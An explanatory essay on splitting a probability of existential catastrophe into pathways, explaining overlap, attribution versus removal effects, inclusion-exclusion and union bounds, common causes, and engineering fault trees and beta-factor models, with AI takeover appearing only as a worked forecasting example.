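# Splitting a probability of catastrophe into pathways, and what goes wrong when overlapping pathways are added

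## What it means to split a catastrophe probability into pathways

People who put a number on the chance of a global catastrophe often go on to explain where the number comes from. They list the ways in which the catastrophe could come about and set a probability beside each. Each way is a *pathway*, or route, and the list with its probabilities is a *breakdown*. An invented forecaster might hold that an existential catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening before 2100, and break the figure down like this: AI takeover 5%, engineered pandemic 3%, nuclear war 1%, everything else 1%. (An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, for instance a collapse from which civilization never recovers.)

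The four figures add up to ten, but that does little to show that the split is correct, since anyone can choose four numbers with the right sum. Suppose that a nuclear war breaks out in 2070, governments fall, and a small group then kills the survivors with an engineered virus. The forecaster could count that future under war or under pandemic. Counting it under both would include its probability twice, and the four figures would no longer be a correct breakdown of the total.

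### The event and the period

The *total probability* is the probability that the catastrophe happens by at least one pathway within a stated period. It has a definite value only once the forecaster specifies the event and the period. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count three endpoints as existential: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost any say in civilization's future. A forecaster who counts all three and one who counts only extinction are estimating the probabilities of different events, even if both call the event "doom".

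The total probability also depends on what people do in the meantime. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) generally take assessments to assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep working to reduce risk about as hard as they did when the assessor made the estimate. They suspect that this overstates the danger because it leaves out safeguards not yet invented. They also distinguish probability as a frequency in past observations from probability as a degree of belief. For an event without precedent, the number is mostly a degree of belief, so whoever holds it should give reasons that others can challenge, and breaking the number into pathways is one way to do that.

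### When the entries add up to the total

The entries of a breakdown sum to the total probability of catastrophe if every future that contains the catastrophe falls under exactly one entry. The pathways must therefore be *disjoint*, meaning no future belongs to more than one, and the list must be *exhaustive*, meaning every future with the catastrophe belongs to at least one. The invented forecaster's list is exhaustive because it includes 1% for "everything else", a *residual* that covers routes nobody has named. Disjointness is harder to achieve. The probability that two or more pathways occur in the same future is their *overlap*, and if there is any, the forecaster needs an *assignment rule* that places each shared future under a single entry.

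The causes in most natural lists overlap. The AI pathways that Sienicki and Sienicki describe (autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organizational failure, competitive deployment) are in their words "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent". Competition can weaken safeguards, and misuse can involve autonomous systems. Yet the same paper divides its total into two parts that don't overlap, according to whether a civilization-scale catastrophe happens. Some existential outcomes come with such a catastrophe, while others, such as a gradual and irreversible handover of authority, do not. Each future belongs to only one part even when its causes interact, so disjointness depends on how the forecaster sorts futures.

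Independence is different from disjointness, though people often confuse them. The *conditional probability* of B given A is the probability of B among only the futures that contain A. A and B are *independent* when this equals the plain probability of B, so learning whether A occurs doesn't change the forecaster's probability for B. Disjoint pathways cannot be independent if each has some chance of occurring, because learning that one has occurred reduces the probability of the other to zero. A forecaster can't assume that overlapping pathways are independent either. For example, a world war might make both a pandemic and an AI accident more likely, which would make it a *common cause* of the two.

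### Lists of routes and chains of steps

So far, each pathway has been enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, but in many risk models several things must all go wrong first. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the first kind of model disjunctive and the second conjunctive. The probability of catastrophe is at least that of the most likely condition in a disjunctive model, and at most that of the least likely condition in a conjunctive model.

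We add the probabilities of alternative routes to a catastrophe, correcting for overlap, but multiply the probabilities of successive steps along one route. Beard and colleagues describe researchers who estimated the chance that risky influenza experiments would cause a pandemic by combining the probabilities of two steps, a laboratory-acquired infection and a biosecurity failure. With invented numbers, if the infection has a 10% chance and the failure has a 20% chance *given* the infection, the chain has a 2% chance. Adding the two figures would give 30%, which is not the probability of any event in the chain.

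The words "given the infection" matter because each probability must be conditional on the steps before it. If it is, the probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps are not independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Multiplying unconditional probabilities as if they were conditional is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail together is not necessarily one in a billion, because a single fire or maintenance error could disable them all.

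Real models mix the two shapes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does so in one line:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within the chosen time horizon, and p₂ the probability that it then takes over. After a takeover, the outcome is benign only if the AI is both well aligned with human interests and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. In the first path, one of these requirements fails (p₃). In the second, that requirement holds (1 − p₃) and the other fails (p₄). The formula multiplies the factors within each path, then adds the two products. If all four probabilities were one half, the paths would contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Without the factor (1 − p₃), the total would be 25%, because futures in which both requirements fail would be counted twice. The factor prevents this by assigning all such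 futures to the first path.

The word "pathway" has more than one meaning, so a reader has to check which one an author intends. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it for the step-by-step progression of a scenario, in which each step leads to the next. When a probability of catastrophe is split into pathways, each pathway is a whole route to catastrophe, however many steps it has.

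### Three meanings of "the risk from X"

A forecaster who has fixed the event, the period and the list of pathways can still attach the wrong quantity to each pathway, and everyday use of the word "risk" encourages this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "risk" can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of such an event (smoking is a risk to health), or the event's probability. The phrase "the risk from pandemics" links a probability to a cause without specifying how they are connected, and there are at least three possibilities.

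- *Occurrence*: the probability that X happens in the period, in a form severe enough to cause the catastrophe, whatever else happens.
- *Attribution*: the probability that the catastrophe happens and X is the route that brings it about.
- *Removal effect*: the amount by which the total would fall if X became impossible.

Suppose that an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war each have a 20% chance, over some period, of being bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and suppose (unrealistically) that they are independent. Among 100 equally likely futures, 20 contain such a pandemic and 20 contain such a war. Because the two are independent, 20% of the 20 pandemic futures, or 4, also contain the war. That leaves 16 futures with only the pandemic, 16 with only the war and 64 with neither. The chance of at least one is therefore 16 + 16 + 4 out of 100, or 36%.

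| What "the risk from" each route means | Pandemic | War | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Attribution, with the overlap split evenly | 18% | 18% | 36% |
| Removal effect | 16% | 16% | 32% |

The occurrence figures sum to 40% because the 4 shared futures are counted twice, once under each heading. The removal effects sum to 32% because those futures are counted under neither. If the pandemic were impossible, the war would still destroy the world in 20 futures out of 100, including the 4 shared ones, so the total would fall from 36% to 20%, a drop of 16 points. Only attribution gives a true breakdown, in which the entries sum to the total.

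Someone has to choose the rule that assigns shared futures to pathways, and an even split is only one option. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses an even split for a worker who smoked, breathed asbestos and developed lung cancer: a sole active cause bears 100% of the responsibility, and two active causes bear 50% each. The paper contrasts this with the last-click rule in online advertising, which credits a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer clicked. A last-click rule for catastrophes would assign the war-then-virus future to the virus. In the two-route example, a rule that assigned every shared future to the pandemic would give 20% for the pandemic and 16% for the other route, which also sum to 36%. The probabilities alone give no reason to prefer one rule over another, so a breakdown is incomplete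 unless it states its rule.

Removal effects need no such rule, but their sum can miss the total in either direction. It falls short when each route suffices by itself, as in the example. Epidemiologists call this redundancy: Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, describe people who would have become ill even without one of the causes they had acquired. The sum overshoots when routes need each other. Suppose that in 10 futures out of 100 the virus finishes humanity only because a war has already wrecked civilization, and that no other future contains the catastrophe. Preventing the war saves all 10, and so does preventing the virus. The removal effects are 10 points each and sum to 20, twice the total. Luo and colleagues find the same thing with smoking and asbestos, where separate calculations of how far each cause was necessary can sum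 to well over 100%. VanderWeele (2010), in *Attributable Fractions for Sufficient Cause Interactions*, accordingly keeps two quantities apart, the share of disease due to a given cause and the share that removing it would eliminate. (Estimating such shares from data brings difficulties of its own.)

*Existential Risk is a single category*, the essay that the war-then-virus case comes from, argues that what matters is how much each factor contributes to the chance of any existential catastrophe. According to the essay, whether such a future belongs to nuclear weapons or to bioterrorism doesn't matter and has no well-defined answer, because the definition of existential risk doesn't refer to a cause. A factor's contribution in this sense is close to its removal effect, and it can be large even for factors that may never directly cause a catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential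 risk factor* uses that term for anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. Climate change might be assigned almost none of the probability under attribution and still have a sizeable removal effect, if it makes wars more likely.

The essay is right about decisions, but it goes too far if it means that attribution is useless. A commenter objected that direct effects are much easier to reason about. The author answered that one can still isolate factors, as long as one doesn't then leave out part of what a factor does. The reply to this was that nobody can look more than fifty years ahead without leaving some part out. Both sides seem to have a point, because the removal effect is often both the quantity people want and the harder one to estimate.

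### What people use breakdowns for

One use of a breakdown is to explain a view. It shows critics which dangers the forecaster has in mind, whereas a bare 36% gives them nothing to examine. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that finer models reveal the mechanisms that drive a risk but lose accuracy. Its modelers leave out any step whose failures repeat those of an earlier step, since these would count twice, and they stop splitting where the choice of sub-parts would add more error than an expert's overall judgment. A forecaster explaining a view can mislead readers by quoting occurrence figures as if they were a breakdown. If the forecaster estimated the total first, the figures will not add up to it, and if the forecaster got the total by adding them, it will be too high, at 40% instead of the 36% that follows from the same beliefs.

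Breakdowns also help people find out where they disagree. Two forecasters with totals of 5% and 40% can compare entries and see whether the gap lies in pandemics or in AI. This works only if the entries mean the same thing. Two forecasters who agree on every detail of the example above may still put the pandemic at 20% and 16%, because one reports its probability of occurring and the other its removal effect, and they may then argue about virology. Forecasters who disagree can also give matching entries, if one person's 16% is a probability of occurrence and the other's is what remains after subtracting a large overlap.

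The most consequential use of these numbers is in deciding how to divide effort among risks. Beard and colleagues hold that setting priorities requires numbers, and *Total existential risk*, another entry on the same forum, proposes comparing risks by their contribution to the total, on the assumption that existential catastrophes are all about equally bad. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that AI catastrophe scenarios have become sophisticated, while methods for ranking them or giving them probabilities remain limited. Some advice still relies heavily on such numbers. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a review of one chapter of Toby Ord's book on existential risk, quotes his principle that where risks are equally tractable, or where nobody knows which is more so, each should receive resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk. The reviewers object that the principle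 depends on an unproven conjecture, and that some risks look far more tractable than others from the start. "Contribution" can also mean either attribution or removal effect, and for a factor such as climate change the two could lead to very different budgets.

The removal effect is the better guide for this purpose. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, start from the observation that what matters is whether *any* of the catastrophes occurs, so if the risks are independent, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. In the two-route example, that is 80% × 80%, or 64%. Cutting the pandemic risk from 20% to 15% raises it to 68%. Survival rises by four points rather than five because the war still destroys everything in a fifth of the futures where the pandemic is prevented.

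A point of reduction also raises overall survival more when it comes off the larger risk. If the war risk were 60%, cutting the pandemic risk by five points would raise overall survival from 32% to 34%, while cutting the war risk by five points would raise it to 36%. People do not find this intuitive. In experiments by Elga and colleagues, 2,072 participants divided a budget among independent risks and gave too little to those with the lowest chance of survival. This error matters less when the risks are small. In a forum discussion of the paper, Elga (2025) considered two risks with survival chances of 90% and 99%. A small improvement to the first raises overall survival by 10% more than the same improvement to the second, and he agreed that the difference is modest above 90%. A forecaster whose routes each stand at 1% or 2% can add them with little harm, provided that they are close to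 independent and that no route works mainly by enabling another.

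## The mathematics of adding overlapping routes

When routes have high probabilities or share causes, the sum of their probabilities can be several times the total probability of catastrophe, depending on how often the routes occur in the same future. In the calculations below, each route's figure is the probability that it occurs.

### Counting each future once

With two routes, A and B, the correction takes one step:

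P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The sum P(A) + P(B) double-counts futures that contain both routes, so we subtract the overlap, P(A and B), to count them once. In the earlier example, the pandemic and the war each have a 20% chance and the overlap is 4%, so the probability of at least one is 20% + 20% − 4% = 36%.

With a third route, the subtraction goes too far and something has to be put back:

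P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

A future with exactly two of the routes is added twice and subtracted once, so it counts once. A future with all three is added three times and subtracted three times, once for each pair, which would leave it uncounted if the last term didn't add it back.

The general rule, *inclusion-exclusion*, continues the pattern: add the single probabilities, subtract those of all pairs, add those of all triples, and keep alternating. Adler, Karp and Ross (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union*, prove it by considering a single future in which m routes occur, with m ≥ 1. That future contributes m to the first sum, the number of pairs among the m routes to the second, and so on. The alternating total of these contributions is 1, because the binomial expansion of (1 − 1)^m equals zero.

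The inclusion-exclusion rule is exact, but it requires seven probabilities for three routes and 1,023 for ten. Hardly anyone has beliefs detailed enough to supply all of these, which include the chance that a particular six of the ten routes all occur.

The error from plain addition is easier to describe. As Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017), in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*, set out, a future with k routes appears k times in the sum, which is k − 1 times too many. It follows that

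sum − total = the expected number of routes beyond the first

where a future with one route or none contributes zero. In the pandemic and war example, each of the 4 shared futures contains one surplus route.

### What the single figures settle

The number of surplus routes can't be negative, so the sum is never below the total. This is *Boole's inequality*, also called the union bound. The total also can't be smaller than any one route, since every future with that route contains the catastrophe. Together with the fact that no probability exceeds 1, this gives the *Fréchet bounds*:

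largest single route ≤ total ≤ the smaller of the sum and 1

Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter limits are possible without information about how the events depend on each other, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004). Three routes of 10% each could therefore have a combined probability anywhere from 10%, if they always occur together, to 30%, if no two ever do.

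Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give an example with eight equally likely futures. One person dies in four of them and another dies in two, so their individual risks are 50% and 25%. The chance of at least one death depends on how often they die in the same future. It is 50% (four futures out of eight) if the first person also dies in both futures where the second dies, 62.5% (five) if they die together in only one, and 75% (six) if they never die together. Independence also implies 62.5%.

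A forecaster who knows only the direction of the dependence can narrow the range. For two events, Ferson and colleagues show that positive dependence puts the total between the largest route and the figure for independence, while negative dependence puts it between that figure and the sum. The total for the pandemic and the war would lie between 20% and 36% if each made the other more likely, and between 36% and 40% if each made the other less likely. The first range is four times as wide, so for two routes of modest size, wrongly assuming independence can overstate the total badly but can't understate it by much.

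The sum can also exceed 100%. The forecaster's beliefs can still be consistent, but the routes must overlap, and the sum sets a minimum for how much. Routes with probabilities of 60% and 70% must occur together in at least 30% of futures. If six routes sum to 129%, the average number of routes beyond the first in each future must be at least 0.29. Capping such a sum at 100% gives the highest possible probability of catastrophe, which is rarely the best estimate.

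### Independent routes

If the routes are independent, the single figures determine the total completely. The chance of survival is then the product of the chances of escaping each route, as it was for the pandemic and the war, so

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The table compares this formula with the plain sum.

| Routes | Sum | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 at 1% | 4% | 3.9% |
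| 10 at 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 4 at 5% | 20% | 18.5% |
| 4 at 10% | 40% | 34.4% |
| 10 at 10% | 100% | 65.1% |
| 6 at 20% | 120% | 73.8% |

Adding routes can overstate the total considerably even when each route is small, if there are many of them. A hundred independent routes of 0.5% each sum to 50%, while the total probability is 39.4%. The size of the sum is a more reliable guide to the error than the size of each route. For independent routes, the sum overstates the total by less than half the square of the sum. That is less than 0.5 percentage points when the sum is 10%, 2 points when it is 20%, and 8 points when it is 40%.

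Adding the probabilities of overlapping routes overstates the probability of catastrophe by at most the sum of the pairwise overlaps, where an overlap is the probability that two routes both occur. A future in which m routes occur is counted m times, which is m − 1 too many, and it contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs of routes, which is at least m − 1. If the routes are independent, each overlap is the product of two routes' probabilities, and these products add up to less than half the square of the sum of the routes' probabilities.

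Engineers use a similar rule of thumb when they estimate the chance of a system failure from a list of the fault combinations that would cause it. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) describes the double counting as very small for failure probabilities below 1 in 1,000, but says it can be significant when events with a probability above 10% appear in many of the combinations.

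The error also has a limit when the routes are independent. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) reports that the sum, capped at 100%, is never more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the total for independent routes. With n routes of probability 1/n each, the ratio approaches this limit as n grows, and it is already 1.54 for the ten routes of 10% in the table. The error can exceed this limit when routes are not independent. For example, if three routes of 10% always occur together, the sum is three times the total.

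### A common cause, worked in full

Routes that share a cause usually fall between independence and complete coincidence. Suppose that some background condition, for instance a breakdown of cooperation among the major powers, has a 25% chance of arising. Each of three routes to catastrophe has a 34% chance if the condition arises and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of each route is

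0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 2% = 8.5% + 1.5% = 10%

A forecaster who knew only these overall figures might add them and get 30%, or assume independence and get 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

To find the true total, suppose also that the condition is the only thing that links the routes, so that they are independent of each other once it is known whether the condition has arisen. If it has, the world escapes all three routes with probability 0.66³, or 28.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is 71.3%. If it hasn't, the world escapes with probability 0.98³, or 94.1%, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.9%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

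0.25 × 71.3% + 0.75 × 5.9% = 22.2%

Inclusion-exclusion gives the same answer. Any two routes occur together with probability 0.25 × 0.34² + 0.75 × 0.02², or 2.92%, compared with 1% under independence. All three occur together with probability 0.98%, compared with 0.1%. The total is therefore 30% − 3 × 2.92% + 0.98%, or 22.2%.

Out of 10,000 futures, the routes would be spread like this:

| Routes that occur | With the common cause | If independent |
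|---|---|---|
| None | 7,778 | 7,290 |
| Exactly one | 1,543 | 2,430 |
| Exactly two | 581 | 270 |
| All three | 98 | 10 |

Both columns contain 3,000 occurrences of a route, apart from rounding. The common cause concentrates them in fewer futures, and where one route is already enough for a catastrophe, a second one in the same future adds nothing to the total probability of catastrophe. Bernard and colleagues prove that for two risks with fixed separate probabilities, a higher correlation always means more joint occurrences and a larger variance in how many of the two happen. This lowers the probability that at least one route occurs, but when disaster requires several safeguards to fail, a shared cause that defeats them together raises the probability of disaster.

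The drop from 27.1% to 22.2% doesn't show that common causes make the world safer, because the comparison holds each route at 10% and the condition is responsible for most of that 10%. If the condition could not arise, each route would stand at 2% and the total would be 5.9%. Removing it would therefore lower the total by more than 16 points, even though it isn't listed as a route. A forecaster who discovers a link between routes should first check whether the figures already include it. If they don't, the forecaster should raise them, which may well raise the total, before correcting for overlap.

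The correlation coefficient is a poor way to think about such links. In this example the correlation between any two routes is only 0.21, which sounds weak, yet learning that one route has occurred raises the probability of another from 10% to 29%. A correlation of −0.11 also sounds weak, but it is the lowest possible for two routes that each have a 10% probability, according to a formula from Bernard and colleagues, and it means the two never occur together. A forecaster would do better to ask how likely the second route would be if the first occurred, then multiply the answer by the probability of the first to get the overlap, which is the probability that both occur.

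### Lists that add up exactly

Routes that exclude one another are the opposite extreme from routes with a strong common cause. For example, one route might need a single power to dominate the world, while another needs evenly matched rivals throughout the period. If three routes each have a probability of 10% and no two can occur in the same future, the total is 30%, with no overlap to subtract.

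One catastrophe can also pre-empt the others by happening first. If humanity goes extinct in 2050, a war in 2070 can't cause the extinction. In that case, adding the routes' probabilities gives the exact total only if each one allows for pre-emption. Suppose that each of three independent routes would have a 10% chance if the other two were impossible. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the total risk is 27.1%. If the routes are equally likely to happen first, each has a third of that total, or about a 9.03% chance of being the one that does. The 10% figures add up to 30% instead, because each is calculated as if the other two routes were impossible.

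A forecaster with overlapping routes can also make them disjoint by redefining the entries. The method is to put the routes in some order and count under each one only the futures that no earlier route has claimed:

total = P(A) + P(B and not A) + P(C and neither A nor B) + …

Each future in which the catastrophe happens is now counted once, under the first of its routes on the list. In the common-cause example the three entries are 10%, 7.08% and 5.14%, which sum to 22.2%. The list need not follow the order of events in time, but its order affects the shares because the first route's entry includes all of its overlap with the others.

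People may find it easier to estimate the same quantities as conditional probabilities: the chance of A, then the chance of B supposing that A doesn't happen, then the chance of C supposing that neither does. For the three routes in the example, these are 10%, 7.9% and 6.2%. They fall because the absence of A is evidence that the background condition hasn't arisen. Without A, the probability of the condition drops from 25% to 18%, and without A or B it drops to 13%. Multiplying the corresponding chances of escape gives

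1 − 0.900 × 0.921 × 0.938 = 22.2%

This formula replaces the plain probabilities in the formula for independent routes with conditional ones, which makes it exact for any routes. The version with plain probabilities needs the independence assumption only because those probabilities are not adjusted for earlier routes not having occurred.

### Bounds from pairwise overlaps

Conditioning in order requires judgments about several routes at once, which become harder as the list grows. Judgments about two routes at a time are easier and are often enough to narrow the total to a small range.

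The lower limit comes from stopping inclusion-exclusion after the pairs. Since the sum overstates the total by at most the pairwise overlaps,

total ≥ sum of the routes − sum of all pairwise overlaps

This is the second of the *Bonferroni bounds*, named after the statistician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni. The first is Boole's inequality. Stopping after the triples gives another upper limit, and the bounds continue to alternate between lower and upper limits. In the common-cause example, the pairwise lower limit is 30% − 3 × 2.92% = 21.2%.

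For an upper limit that uses the overlaps, it helps to return to the ordered list. The entry for B is exactly P(B) minus its overlap with A. The entry for C excludes futures with A and futures with B, so it is at most P(C) minus whichever of those two overlaps is larger. Each route after the first can thus have one overlap subtracted, that with some earlier route:

total ≤ sum of the routes − one overlap for each route after the first

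*An upper bound for the probability of a union* (Hunter, 1976) shows how to choose these overlaps so that the upper limit is as low as possible. We draw each route as a dot and each overlap as a line between two dots. We add the lines in order, starting with the largest overlap and skipping any line that would close a loop, until all the dots are connected. We then subtract the overlaps on those lines from the sum of the routes' probabilities. With three routes there are two lines, so the upper limit in the common-cause example is 30% − 2 × 2.92% = 24.2%.

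With the pairwise overlaps known, the total must therefore lie between 21.2% and 24.2%, whereas the individual probabilities alone allow anything from 10% to 30%. The true total is 22.2%. The independence formula's 27.1% is outside the narrower range, so someone who had estimated the pairwise overlaps could have ruled it out without identifying the background condition.

An example from Ramachandra and Natarajan shows how the choice of lines works when the overlaps differ. Their four events have probabilities of 35%, 19%, 13% and 20%, which sum to 87%. The largest overlaps are 3.0% (first and fourth), 2.2% (first and third), 1.9% (third and fourth) and 1.8% (second and fourth). Hunter's method skips the 1.9% overlap because it would close a loop, and subtracts the other three for an upper limit of 80.0%. Subtracting all six overlaps, which total 10.7%, gives a lower limit of 76.3%. Ramachandra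 and Natarajan solve an optimization problem over every possible pattern of occurrence and show that the best upper limit these figures allow is 78.4%. Hunter's limit is less than two points higher and can be calculated by hand.

The method also suits people whose judgments are rough. Ramachandra and Natarajan cite a proof that if one knows only that each overlap is *at least* a certain size, no upper limit can improve on Hunter's. For a pandemic and a war, "at least 2% of futures contain both" is a more realistic statement than an exact figure. For events that form a sequence, *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) includes a simpler version that links each event only to the next. Its limit is usually looser, but it requires no search.

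Pairwise overlaps are less helpful when the routes have high probabilities. Adler and colleagues consider six events with probabilities from 19% to 24%, which sum to 129%, and set the overlaps to what independence would imply. The pairwise lower limit is 59.75%. Hunter's upper limit is 103.8%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Including the triple overlaps lowers the upper limit to 79.55%, and one of the paper's improved formulas uses them to raise the lower limit to 69.65%. If the events are fully independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 76.6%.

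The pairwise lower limit can be negative. Four routes of 10% that always occur together sum to 40%, but they form six pairs with an overlap of 10% each, so the limit is −20%. Yang and colleagues derive a lower limit that avoids this by dividing the square of the sum by the sum plus twice the total of the pairwise overlaps. For the four coinciding routes this gives 0.16/(0.4 + 1.2), or 10%, which is the true probability. But it can also be the weaker limit, as in the common-cause example, where it gives 18.9% and subtracting the overlaps gives 21.2%.

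Working with pairs of routes can lead to two further errors. The first is to apply the independence formula to the whole list because every pair is independent. For example, let A be heads on the first of two fair coin tosses, B heads on the second, and C the event that the two tosses match. Each has a probability of 50%, and any two are independent. The formula gives an 87.5% chance that at least one happens, but the true figure is 100%, because two tails count as a match. The second error is to assume that pairwise figures that are possible separately are also possible together. Two routes of 50% can be disjoint, but three can't all be disjoint from one another, because their probabilities would add up to 150%.

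### When one assumption governs several estimates

So far, this section has treated the probabilities as known. A forecaster is usually unsure of them, and errors in the estimates for different routes may be correlated. This problem is separate from overlap, because estimates for disjoint routes can all depend on the same assumption, such as how well governments respond to emergencies.

If a forecaster thinks each of four disjoint routes is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 9%, the average is 5% per route and 20% for the sum. The average of the sum doesn't depend on how the uncertainties about the routes are related, but the spread around it does.

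If the four uncertainties are independent, high values for some routes tend to offset low values for others. The sum can be 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% or 36%, and the probability that it reaches 36% is 1 in 16. If a single assumption governs all four, they are all high or all low together, so the sum is either 4% or 36%, with equal probability. The *standard deviation*, the usual measure of spread, is 4 percentage points for each route. For the sum, it is 4 × √4 = 8 points under independence and 4 × 4 = 16 points under the shared assumption. If every pair of uncertainties has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 12.6 points. The standard deviation under the shared assumption exceeds the one under independence by a factor equal to the square root of the number of routes. With ten similar routes that share one assumption, a forecaster who treats the uncertainties as independent will therefore report a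 range less than a third as wide as it should be.

If the routes can overlap, shared uncertainty also lowers the average total. Suppose the four routes would be independent if their true probabilities were known. With separate uncertainties, the forecaster's total is 18.5%, the same as for four independent routes of 5%. With a shared assumption, it is the average of 3.9% (all four at 1%) and 31.4% (all four at 9%), or 17.7%. The unknown assumption acts like the background condition in the earlier example, because once one route has occurred, the forecaster has reason to think all four probabilities are high.

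When probabilities are small, uncertainty about how likely each route is can matter much more than uncertainty about how the routes overlap. Ferson and colleagues consider one event with a probability between 0.15% and 0.25% and another with a probability between 0.025% and 0.035%. If the events are independent, the probability of at least one happening is between about 0.175% and 0.285%. If they never happen together, the limits are the same to three significant figures. If the less likely event happens only when the other does, the limits fall to 0.15% and 0.25%. Better estimates of the two probabilities would therefore narrow the range far more than learning how the events are related.

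Shared assumptions also affect which research would be most informative. In the example of the four disjoint routes, suppose the forecaster learns whether one route's probability is 1% or 9%. If the uncertainties are independent, the total moves by 4 points, to 16% or 24%. If one assumption determines all four probabilities, the same finding also reveals the other three, and the total moves by 16 points, to 4% or 36%.

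## Engineered systems: fault trees and failures with a shared cause

Engineers also break disasters down into pathways, but unlike forecasters of human extinction, they can count how often some of the parts fail. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, they trace a rare disaster back to ordinary failures, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) dates the method's rise to the Apollo space program. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a 1975 study of nuclear reactors as the first large-scale use of the method's two main tools, the fault tree and the event tree.

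### Fault trees and cut sets

A *fault tree* starts from the failure engineers fear, called the top event, and works backward to the smaller failures that could produce it. Gates join the levels of the tree. At an OR gate, any one of the failures below is enough to cause the failure above, while an AND gate requires all of them. One tree can therefore represent both alternative routes and chains of steps.

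In a hypothetical cooling system, two pumps draw water through one valve, and either pump can do the job alone. Cooling fails if the valve sticks (0.05%) OR if both pumps stop (an AND gate). Each pump stops if it breaks down (1%) OR if the pumps' shared electricity supply fails (0.2%).

Working through this tree gate by gate gives each pump about a 1.2% chance of stopping, and multiplying the two gives 0.0144% for the loss of both. That is wrong because the pumps share an electricity supply, so a single power failure stops them together. Engineers avoid the mistake by first reducing the tree to its *minimal cut sets*, the smallest sets of failures that suffice to cause the top event. In this system they are the stuck valve, the power failure, and the breakdown of both pumps. Adding the last two gives the true chance of losing both pumps, about 0.2% + 0.01% = 0.21%, or about fifteen times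 the gate-by-gate figure.

Engineers often estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the cut sets. Here that gives 0.05% + 0.2% + 0.01% = 0.26%, compared with an exact 0.2599% if the basic failures are independent. This sum, called the *rare-event approximation*, is the union bound, so it can't be too low as long as the list of cut sets is complete and the probability of each is right.

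Adding the probabilities of cut sets gives a good approximation when failures are rare, but the error grows as they become more likely. In a system that has three pumps and needs two of them, any two breakdowns form a cut set, so each pump belongs to two of the three cut sets. If each pump independently has a 1% chance of breaking down, the cut sets sum to 0.03% and the true figure is 0.0298%. If each has a 20% chance, they sum to 12% and the true figure is 10.4%. Forecasters who add several routes to catastrophe at 10% or 20% each are using this approximation well outside the range it suits.

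### Event trees

An *event tree* works in the opposite direction. It starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system in turn, according to whether that system works. Each path from the first event to the end of a branch is one complete sequence of events.

Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Emergency power then fails 1% of the time, and without it the core overheats. If the power works, the cooling pumps fail 2% of the time, and the core also overheats. Over 100,000 years we would expect 100 bursts. On average, the power fails in 1 of them and the pumps fail in 1.98 of the other 99 (99 × 2%), so the core overheats 2.98 times.

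We can add those two figures without correcting for overlap, because the power failed in one sequence and worked in the other, so no burst can belong to both. The tree's branches are disjoint by construction, and together they cover every possible combination of answers to the questions in the tree. The 99 in the second figure corresponds to the factor (1 − p₃) in the formula for AI takeover quoted earlier.

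As in any chain of steps, the probability on each branch must be conditional on the earlier steps, including the event that started the sequence. An earthquake that bursts the pipe may also knock out the emergency power, in which case the 1% that engineers measured under normal conditions doesn't apply. Reactor studies combine event trees, which lay out the sequences, with fault trees, which are used to calculate the chance that each safety system fails.

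### Two pumps and a shared cause

A fault tree can show a shared cause that the engineers know about, such as the electricity supply, but many other shared causes never appear in it as separate events. A maintenance crew may fit the same wrong part to both pumps, or both pumps may share a manufacturer's faulty design. When one such cause makes several components fail at about the same time, engineers call the result a *common-cause failure*.

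The *beta-factor model*, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s, represents these causes with a single number. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. If each of two pumps fails on 1% of the occasions when it is needed, and beta is one tenth, then shared failures stop both pumps on 0.1% of occasions, and each pump fails separately on about 0.9%. The chance that both fail is about 0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.108%.

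| Out of 100,000 calls on the pumps | Independent | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 10 | 108 |
| Exactly one fails | 1,980 | 1,784 |
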